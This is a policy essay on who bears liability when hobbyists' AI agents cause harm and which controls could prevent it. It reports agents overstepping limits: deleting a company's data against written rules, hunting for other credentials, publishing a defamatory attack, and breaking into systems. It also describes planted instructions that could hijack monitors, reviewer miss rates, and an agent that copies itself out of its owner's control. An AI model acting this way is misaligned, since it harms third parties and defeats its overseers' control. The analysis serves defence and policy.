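In the United States, a private individual who sues for defamation must usually show at least *negligence*, as the victim of an ordinary accident would. The coach has a good argument that Ruth was negligent, because she let a program publish claims about real people without reading any of them.

If he were famous, his case would be much harder to win. American public figures must show that whoever published the claim knew it was false or seriously doubted it. Ruth never read the post, so she had no doubts about it, and her inattention could help her in court.

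The coach probably can't sue the company that hosts her blog, because a 1996 American law shields websites from liability for what other people say on them (Schneier, 2026). In *AI and Liability*, Schneier argues that courts should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, as they would a human representative. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a discount its chatbot had promised, although the airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. That case concerned a company and its own customer, so it is only a rough guide to a case between a hobbyist and a stranger.

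California's AB 316 removes a similar excuse. People sued over an AI system that they built, altered or used cannot defend themselves by blaming the system, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). The rule applies to hobbyists as well as OpenAI. But the coach still has to prove his case against Ruth, and she can still argue that she was careful or that somebody else was at fault.

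Under *strict liability*, a defendant pays even if they took every reasonable precaution, as someone who blasts rock with explosives often must. The lawyer Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk agents pose. When a careful owner's agent harms someone, a negligence rule leaves the victim with the loss. Employers already pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employers themselves did nothing wrong. If courts took Schneier's comparison that far, Ruth would be liable for the post however careful she had been. According to PYMNTS's summary of an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, courts are likely to focus on whether the deployer authorised what the agent did.

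*Product liability* would let a victim sue the company behind the software. A new EU directive explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Agent Liability EU explains that if several companies contributed to the same damage, the victim can recover the whole amount from any one of them.

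The directive would not help the coach, though, because it covers injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost personal data, but not a damaged reputation. It also excludes free software supplied outside a business. Volunteers who maintain a framework would therefore usually not be liable, while a company that sold a product built on their work could be liable for the product's defects.

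### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Several people could have prevented the post about the coach. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to make whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply pay for it, which gives that person a reason to prevent it.

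Suppose 100,000 owners let their agents publish posts the owners haven't read. If each owner spent $50 worth of time a year checking posts, the total would be $5 million a year. If the framework maintainer could prevent the same harm for $200,000 by holding back any post that accuses a named person, the maintainer should do it. Railway was in a similar position when it added a 48-hour delay to deletions, which was far easier than making every customer's agent reliable.

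Who can prevent an accident at the lowest cost depends on the precaution needed. Only Ruth knows that one of her folders contains children's medical notes, so she is best placed to keep it away from the agent. For each kind of accident, a court would have to work out what precautions each person could have taken and what those would have cost.

The approach also assumes that whoever is held liable can pay. Many frameworks are built by volunteers, and a $1 million judgment against a volunteer would cover very little of the damage.

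### A deployer with $20,000

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell, analyses how liability affects people who have too little money to pay for the harm they cause. Because these "judgment-proof" people cannot lose more than they own, the threat of a lawsuit gives them too little reason to be careful.

Suppose a deployer has $20,000 in assets and runs an agent that, without precautions, has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 million of harm to other people. Separate accounts and regular checks would cost $2,000 a year and cut the chance to 0.2 per cent.

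The precautions reduce expected harm by $8,000 a year (0.8 per cent of $1 million), so they are easily worth their $2,000 cost. But the deployer can lose only $20,000. Under strict liability, the precautions therefore save the deployer only $160 a year (0.8 per cent of $20,000), and a self-interested deployer skips them. The deployer would need assets of $250,000 for the precautions to be worth buying.

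A negligence rule works slightly better. A deployer who takes the precautions owes nothing if an accident happens anyway, so taking them saves the full 1 per cent of $20,000, or $200 a year. That is still far below $2,000, but assets of $200,000 would now be enough to justify the precautions.

These figures assume that every victim finds the deployer, sues and wins. If only one in ten did, the precautions would save a negligent deployer $20 a year. American bankruptcy law reduces the threat further, because people can usually clear debts from negligence but not those from wilful and malicious injury. Shavell's argument applies only to owners who think mainly about what they could lose.

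### Insurance, deeper pockets and licences

Governments could require deployers to buy liability insurance, as most require of drivers. If the insurer could tell careful deployers from careless ones, it would charge the deployer in the example at least $10,000 a year without precautions and about $2,000 with them. The deployer would then save $8,000 on premiums by spending $2,000 on precautions.

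If insurers can't tell careful deployers from careless ones, everyone pays the same premium and insurance makes things worse, because a deployer no longer risks even the $20,000. Shavell weighs this problem in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance as Solutions to the Judgment-Proof Problem* (2005). Insurers could see more with agents than they usually do, since they could check an agent's settings and logs to learn what it could access and whether anyone approved its actions. But owners would have to share records that may contain their private messages.

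Insurers are also wary of AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in business liability policies. One removes cover for injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation. Another removes cover only for harms such as defamation. American home insurance usually covers accidental injuries and damage to other people's property, but often covers defamation only as an optional extra. Ruth's policy might therefore not cover the coach's claim even if it has no AI exclusion.

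Some insurers have begun to sell cover for AI. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London backed a policy from the start-up Armilla that pays for losses when a company's AI tools perform badly. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance for agents with an audit. Both sell to businesses that can afford an assessment, and an audit would cost far more than most hobbyists spend on their agents. Insurers would also find it hard to offer hobbyists cheap policies, because thousands of them could claim at once.

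A second remedy is to make companies further up the supply chain pay what small deployers can't. If a developer were liable for the other $980,000 in the example, it would have a reason to make its model safer for all its customers. According to PYMNTS, contracts between companies cannot remove a victim's right to sue. Colorado's new law goes further for discrimination claims by dividing fault between developers and deployers and voiding most contract terms that would make one cover the other's liability.

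A developer that had to pay for every accident might refuse to serve hobbyists or insist on monitoring them closely. That could push careless owners towards open-weight models. Holding the developer liable is fairer when it could have prevented the harm, as with a known flaw in the model, than when an owner ignored clear warnings.

Governments could require a licence to run an agent. A short test could teach beginners to keep passwords out of an agent's reach, but the owners in the best-known accidents were already experts. Licences would probably also be harder to enforce than drone registration, which is already difficult even though police can seize a drone. They would be more practical for a narrow group, such as companies whose agents have access to hospital systems, because the hospital could refuse access to any company without a licence.

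### Lawsuits instead of new rules

The Trump administration is relying on lawsuits more than on new rules, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), which summarises Bloomberg reporting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". On 9 October a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm.

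Bessent's argument concerns developers, which have the money to pay. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) suggests why the argument works less well for hobbyists. Shavell compared lawsuits with safety rules on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the person responsible can pay, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what the system costs to run. Lawsuits do better on knowledge and cost, because no regulator can study a million home set-ups, and courts deal only with those that cause harm. But many small deployers could not pay a large claim, and many victims could not find them.

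Legal experts also doubt that existing law covers agents that act on their own. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent. The gym member whose agent removed a stranger from a waiting list had only asked whether this was possible, and the agent has no intent that a court would recognise. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

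That is most likely when the deployer and the developer both took reasonable care. If one of them was careless, the victim can sue for negligence without proving intent, though it may be unclear which one was at fault.

The hacking law can apply even when an agent does what its makers intended. In March 2026 a federal court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from logging in to customers' Amazon accounts. The customers had given permission, but Amazon had not. The case then went to an appeals court. If Amazon wins there too, an agent's owner may not be able to lawfully send it to a website whose operator does not allow it, even to use the owner's own account.

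Two proposals in Congress would make developers easier to sue. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Either could help the victim of a small deployer's agent by letting them sue a company that can pay damages, but neither gives the deployer much more reason to be careful.

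On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, *Los Angeles Times*, November 2026). The case will test whether a company is liable for a break-in that it never asked its agents to carry out.

Even if California wins, the case will be a poor guide to how the law applies to hobbyists. OpenAI had trained the model, was running the agents and could afford to pay, and the victim was a company that kept good records. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) adds that California knew whom to sue. Lopez's main worry is an agent that copies itself to a rented server and pays its own bills, so that it no longer has an owner. Lopez knows of no such case, but Scott Shambaugh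 already had nobody to sue because the owner of the agent MJ Rathbun stayed anonymous.

### The case for exempting small deployers

Rules can easily cost more than the harm they prevent. In the earlier invented example, a million small deployers caused $10 million of everyday harm a year, or $10 each. Even a rule that prevented all of it wouldn't be worthwhile if it cost each deployer more than $10 a year, and most people's time is worth more than that for a single hour of paperwork. A hobbyist also can't spread the cost of a lawyer over millions of customers, as a large company can.

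Exemptions also leave room for experiments. OpenClaw began as one man's weekend project, and he might never have released it if he had needed a risk assessment first. Exemptions protect privacy too, because the government could enforce rules for home agents only by finding out who runs them and what they do. Many people would reasonably object to an inspector reading their agent's logs, which may mention medical appointments and family arguments.

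These arguments are strong against paperwork for everybody but weaker against liability, which costs a careful owner little until something goes wrong. They also depend on the harm staying small. If each of those million deployers had even a tiny chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, a rule that reliably prevented it could be worth far more than $10 per deployer.

The number of employees and the purpose of the work are both poor measures of that danger. Colorado's old exemption would have covered a two-person firm with the passwords to forty hospitals, and the EU's personal exemption may cover an experiment like MJ Rathbun. A better exemption would depend on what the agent can access and do. It could free an agent that handles only its owner's files from special duties, but not one that can publish claims about strangers or open other people's medical records. Regulators could rarely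 check an agent's access inside a home, but a court could apply the distinction after an accident, and a hospital could apply it before handing over a password.

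## Which controls work at which point

The model's developer, the framework maintainer, the hosting company and the service on which the agent acts can all prevent an accident, as can a hospital that withholds a password. A court can act only after an accident has happened. Careless deployers may never read a warning or open a log, so the most useful controls work without their attention.

Deployers also have less control once their agents deal with outsiders. According to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, an organisation that runs every agent in a system can change or stop any of them. In a marketplace shared with other companies, it depends on agreed rules, and on the open internet it depends on infrastructure that no single authority governs. The study mainly advises organisations, but the last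 case also applies to Ruth, whose agent is on the open internet from its first evening.

### Developers: models that pause and accounts under watch

A developer can train a model to stop and ask before it does something irreversible, such as deleting a database or making a large payment. Shavit and colleagues also suggest that a model should choose the least disruptive way to reach its goal, and ask when it is unsure what its user wants. This training protects every customer, including those who never change a setting.

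The evidence that it works is mixed. The model that deleted PocketOS's data ran a destructive command despite written rules against doing so. OpenAI reduced attempts to compromise infrastructure a hundredfold by changing ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, not by retraining the model. A pause also helps only if someone responds sensibly. The agent MJ Rathbun asked its owner about comments on its work, and the owner told it to stop asking.

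Developers can also monitor accounts and close those that show signs of trouble. The nearest precedent is the screening of DNA orders. Danger is easier to recognise there, yet 36 of 38 suppliers filled a risky order in a 2023 test. Monitoring is also expensive. Shavit and colleagues point out that having the same model check everything an agent writes could double the computing cost, while a cheaper model might miss more. A planted instruction that hijacks the agent could also hijack the monitor that reads it.

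Account monitoring misses anyone who runs an open-weight model at home. If an owner switches between developers, as the owner of the agent MJ Rathbun did, each company sees only part of the activity. A trained habit of pausing carries over to open-weight models, since careless owners rarely retrain them, but the developer has to get the training right before release.

### Frameworks: automatic review of risky actions

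Framework maintainers choose the defaults, which most owners never change. OpenClaw's local-only default probably helped keep most of its agents off the public internet, although many owners who used rented servers overrode it.

Maintainers can also limit what an agent may do. Claude Code offers a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can work without reaching the rest of the computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because the user has to configure each new ability. The usual alternative is to ask the user for approval, but users accept 93 per cent of the prompts. In auto mode, a second AI model decides instead.

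Claude Code lets the agent read files, and edit files inside the project folder, without review. The user can undo changes there. The second model reviews other actions, such as running commands or sending data to a website. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations, which might persuade the model to approve something dangerous, and the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain planted instructions.

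A fast filter flags actions that look risky, and the model then checks those more carefully. If the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the agent has to stop and wait for a human. One rule covers almost exactly what happened at PocketOS, where an agent hit a login problem and searched for other credentials.

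Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 ordinary actions by agents its own staff were using, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of the ordinary actions. It missed 17 per cent of the overreaching actions and 5.7 per cent of the attempted leaks.

The fast filter alone would have missed only 6.6 per cent of the 52 cases, but it would have blocked 8.5 per cent of the ordinary actions. Suppose an agent tries 10,000 harmless actions and 100 overreaching ones. The filter alone would block 850 harmless actions and miss about seven overreaching ones. With the second stage, auto mode blocks 40 harmless actions and misses 17 overreaching ones. The user is interrupted 810 fewer times, but some of the ten extra misses may harm other people. A company that sells to users has good reason to include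 the second stage.

The 17 per cent is based on only about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The 52 cases also leave out any overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic warns that auto mode cannot replace careful human review of important systems. But a careless deployer would not do that review anyway, and stopping about five in six dangerous actions is a large improvement on no review.

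Cursor, the programming tool that PocketOS was using, has since introduced a similar reviewer. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it checks, and that about 7 per cent of chats are interrupted at least once. Some business customers had previously seen about 40 per cent of actions blocked. Cursor's reviewer can open files before it decides, which helps when a harmless-looking command runs a dangerous script but could expose it to planted instructions.

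Both sets of figures come from the companies that make the products. Cursor's figures also measure convenience more than safety, since they don't show how many blocked actions were dangerous or how many dangerous actions got through. But Cursor has an advantage in reaching careless people because its reviewer is on by default for new users, whereas Claude Code users have to choose auto mode.

Reviewers of this kind mainly check whether an action fits what the user asked for, which seriously limits their use against third-party harm. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but treated a vague request as permission. MJ Rathbun's owner had told the agent to blog often and respond to comments without asking, so a reviewer might well have concluded that the owner had consented to the attack on Scott Shambaugh. Some of Anthropic's rules do protect other people,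 such as one against changing shared resources the agent did not create. A personal agent would need similar rules on publishing claims about strangers and sending out their data.

Users can still turn off every check in Claude Code with a single option that has "dangerously" in its name. This control also doesn't cover people who keep old versions or use frameworks without a reviewer.

### Marketplaces and hosting companies

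Marketplaces can scan add-ons before listing them. Bavarian inspectors did something similar with biology kits, but they could grow the contents to identify them. An add-on may seem harmless during a scan and still do damage once it has access to someone's mailbox. No good count exists of malicious installations before and after OpenClaw began blocking add-ons that failed a scan. Scanning also doesn't help owners whose agents write their own tools.

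AI companies and hosting companies can check who their customers are. A hosting company could follow the approach used for DNA orders by verifying every customer's name and contact details, and asking further questions only of those who open an agent's control page to the internet or run many agents.

Such checks would help warnings reach the owners of insecure systems, though they would not make anyone more careful. Outside researchers often cannot contact these owners, but a company with customer records could pass on a complaint the same day. The drawback is that more companies would hold information about who runs which agents.

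Hosts could also act before anyone complains. Shavit and colleagues suggest automatic shutdowns when a warning sign, such as a sudden influx of work from unknown accounts, passes a threshold. Stock exchanges similarly suspend trading after a sharp fall in prices. Automatic shutdowns could limit a correlated failure, but a badly chosen threshold would also stop harmless agents.

Quarantine has the best evidence of any control here, because researchers randomly assigned customers with Mirai infections to it. For an exposed agent, a host could block outside access to the control page while leaving the rest of the server running. The host would not need to wait for a complaint, since security companies already find these pages from outside. Quarantine would miss agents that run at home or with a less strict host, and agents that are badly supervised but not exposed.

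### Deployers: tests and time limits

Training owners is the weakest of these controls. American drone hobbyists take a safety test, but no study has isolated its effect. The owners in the best-known AI agent accidents already knew more than a short course could teach. Licences and insurance could work for companies that handle hospital systems, but they would hardly work for hobbyists.

Time limits would demand less of the owner. Shavit and colleagues propose that agents stop periodically until a human reauthorises them. A twelve-hour limit would have interrupted MJ Rathbun's 59-hour run, but the agent had already published its attack in the eighth hour. Time limits also wouldn't help if the owner approved each extension without looking at the agent's work.

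### Services: limits, delays and separate entrances

A service can protect itself from agents whatever model or framework they use. The simplest protection is a rate limit, which restricts how many requests a visitor can make in a given time. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) points out that a website can limit a flood of requests without knowing who is sending them. At present, though, sites mostly block the visitor's internet address, which can also shut out harmless users who share that address and may never learn why they were blocked.

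Rate limits do little to stop a single harmful action. PocketOS lost its data to one command, and the gym waiting-list case involved only one cancellation. A delay or an undo button works better in such cases. Railway, for example, delays deletions by 48 hours, though there are no figures yet on how much data this has saved. But a service can't undo a leak once strangers have read the children's medical notes.

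Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) observe in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that ways of undoing an agent's actions are useful even if few services offer them. But a shared identification system needs many participants before it is very useful. A small booking company can therefore start today by making cancellations reversible.

They also propose agent channels, which are separate entrances to a service for agents only. If a fault spread among agents, the service could close that entrance while people continued to log in. Agents would have a reason to use the channel if it were faster or had higher limits. But many agents can now operate their owner's browser and come in through the human entrance, so services may soon have to make the agent channel attractive.

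### What an agent's identifier would carry

A service that blocks an agent may still not know whose agent it was. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose that each running agent carry an identifier and show it to the services it uses. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which lets people look up that plane's maintenance and accident history.

The identifier would be a code with two parts, one for the AI system and one for the running copy. It would link to the system's documentation, a record of past incidents, and the codes of any agents that created this copy or that it created. If Ruth's agent gave part of a job to a helper agent that then flooded a website, the helper's identifier would link back to Ruth's agent.

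The basic version would not include the owner's name. To trace an owner, someone has to verify a person's or company's identity and link it to the agent, which *Infrastructure for AI Agents* calls identity binding. The name need not be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only under set conditions, as internet providers can release customers' details for a criminal investigation.

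Suppose MJ Rathbun had carried such an identifier, and GitHub had recorded it with each post. Shambaugh could have sent the identifier to the intermediary, which could have forwarded his complaint to the owner without revealing the owner's name. If he had sued, a court could have ordered the intermediary to give him the name.

An identifier would have added little in the other accidents. PocketOS knew whose agent had deleted its data, and the booking company presumably knew which member's account had made the cancellation. Identifiers would also do little against agents that break into a system, because those agents don't request access. They mostly help victims find owners afterwards, although owners who can be found have more reason to be careful.

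### Who would issue it

The company that runs an agent for its user can most easily issue the agent's identifier, since it knows when a new agent starts and usually has the customer's payment details. People who run their own agents have no such company. For them, Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service like Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates browsers use to check a website's address. An agent framework could then request an identifier during installation, without the owner having to do anything.

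Another option is to identify agents through domain names, the addresses of websites. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes a draft system that ties each agent to a domain name, a certificate and a public log. Other agents can then check that they are dealing with, for example, a particular company's payments agent. How much a domain name helps in tracing a hobbyist, though, depends on how well the seller checked who bought it.

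The IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group called Web Bot Auth that is developing a way for websites to verify automated visitors. Under one IETF draft, the visitor signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature with the matching public key.

*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) adds a "card" that can list the operator's name and contact details, the agent's purpose and how many requests to expect. Operators publish their own cards, and nearly every entry is optional. A website could confirm that a request came from the holder of a key, but not that the stated purpose was true. The working group had planned to submit its specifications in April 2026, but the privacy section of the draft card was still unfinished in June.

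American government work has concentrated on businesses. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at NIST, the US standards agency, that would link agents' actions to the people who authorised them. The project's first stage excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, and most websites would see Ruth's agent as one of these. The paper received over 600 responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*), and NIST is planning a demonstration.

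An intelligence official said in August that the US government also lacked a unified system for identifying its own AI agents across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). *AI Identity* (2026) found that no technical standard covers the whole process of delegating a person's authority to an agent.

### Privacy, forgery and exclusion

In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) asks how identifying agents would affect the people behind them. An agent that books appointments, compares medicines and answers email could reveal a great deal about its owner if every service recorded the same identifying code. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could use these codes to track people, as they do with cookies, and that thieves or governments could obtain the list linking codes to names.

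One reply is to use credentials that do not reveal who holds them. In Rescorla and Barnes's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), an agent's operator registers with an organisation called an anchor, which checks that the operator meets its conditions. The agent can then prove to a website that it belongs to one of the anchor's customers without revealing which one. The website can still limit each customer's requests, because the proof lets it detect when a customer tries to claim a second allowance in the same period.

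This would work well against an agent that floods a website, but it would not have helped Shambaugh. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that a site cannot use the system to block a particular agent or audit its behaviour, and the system is deliberately designed to prevent tracing. An operator who can cheaply register several times can also get around the limits. No scheme can give a victim the owner's name and also hide it from everyone. A reasonable compromise is to let agents read web pages anonymously, but require a traceable identifier when they publish claims about people or move large sums. *IDs for AI Systems* similarly favours identifiers for large payments and for contacting humans, and advises against requiring them everywhere.

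A second objection is that identifiers can be forged. Someone could alter an identifier on its way to a website, invent one, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Encrypted connections and digital signatures can prevent much of this, but only if owners protect their keys. If OpenClaw stored an agent's signing key in an unencrypted file, the way it stores access keys, a thief who got into an exposed agent could send spam in its owner's name. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators not to treat an identifier as conclusive evidence.

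The issuer of a certificate may also be careless. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. If issuers compete for customers, the least demanding may attract the people who most need checking, so somebody has to inspect the issuers too.

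The third objection is that identification will shut people out. Nottingham reports concern that every automated visitor might eventually have to identify itself, which would favour large companies and make it harder to introduce new automated visitors. An anchor might, for example, accept only registered companies or charge a $100 fee. Such rules would exclude many careless hobbyists, but also careful ones and some people who use automated tools because of a disability.

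*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should normally be able to send an agent wherever they are entitled to go themselves. Under its proposal, agents would disclose their purpose and who authorised them. In return, websites would restrict agents only to address concrete harms, and by the least restrictive means available. A website could therefore limit an agent that sends thousands of requests, but probably couldn't ban all agents.

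The objection is strong for reading and comparing prices. It is weaker for irreversible actions, because a website cannot tell a careful owner's agent from a careless one's until the harm is done. Services could answer most of the objection by admitting unidentified agents with lower limits and asking for identification only before the riskiest actions. Chan and colleagues likewise want agents without identifiers to keep some access. Identification may even help small operators. Websites now base their trust largely on an agent's internet address, so operators who rent servers lose their reputation whenever they move, as Nottingham notes.

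Careless owners will not add identifiers voluntarily, so frameworks would have to attach them by default. Encrypted web connections are an encouraging precedent. They became normal without central enforcement, mainly because browsers, search engines and other organisations pushed websites to adopt them. Most website owners only had to install a certificate, and Let's Encrypt automated that step.

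### Where the precedents disagree

| Control point | Precedent | Result | Counterpart for agents | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Screening of DNA orders | 36 of 38 suppliers filled a risky test order | Models that pause, account monitoring | Open-weight models run at home |
| Framework | DJI's geofencing | 168 drone incursions at the Los Angeles fires while it was in force | Safe defaults, automatic review | Owners who override them or never update |
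| Marketplace | Inspection of biology kits | Inspectors found contaminated kits and Germany banned imports | Scanning add-ons | Add-ons that misbehave only after the scan |
| Host | Quarantine of Mirai infections | 92% clean, compared with 74% of customers left alone | Blocking access to exposed agents | Agents that move home or to a lax host |
| Deployer | Drone safety test | No measured effect | Training, licences, time limits | Owners who know the rules and don't pay attention |
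| Receiving service | Railway's delay on deletions | Too recent to measure | Rate limits, undo periods, separate entrances | Leaks, which nobody can undo |
| Several points at once | Remote ID for drones | Equipment listed on only half of commercial registrations | Agent identifiers | Self-run agents without one |

Quarantine by internet providers and Remote ID for drones both depend on connecting a device to a person. Quarantine worked far better because the provider already knew its customers and could cut off a service they needed, whereas police usually learned a drone owner's name only after the flight was over. An agent identifier will probably be most useful to a company that can also suspend the agent, and least useful in a registry whose operator can't.

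The two main examples of safe defaults also had different results. OpenClaw's local-only setting seems to have protected most owners, while DJI's geofencing let many drones through. This may be partly because a geofence needs a current map, and a new fire can make the map out of date within hours. The local-only setting needs no outside information. Automatic review of agents' actions is more like the geofence, because the reviewer has to judge each new situation. Neither example had a comparison group, though, so both results could have other explanations.

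Amateur biology seems to show that a community can manage with little more than a code of ethics, but drone pilots often broke binding rules. The most likely explanation is that drones are easy to fly, while dangerous germs are difficult to grow. Agents are also easy to use, so drone pilots are the better guide to how agents' owners will behave.

Hosting companies could settle part of this disagreement by repeating the Mirai experiment. They could randomly assign customers with exposed agents either to receive an email or to have outside access blocked, then count how many agents are still open to strangers a month later.
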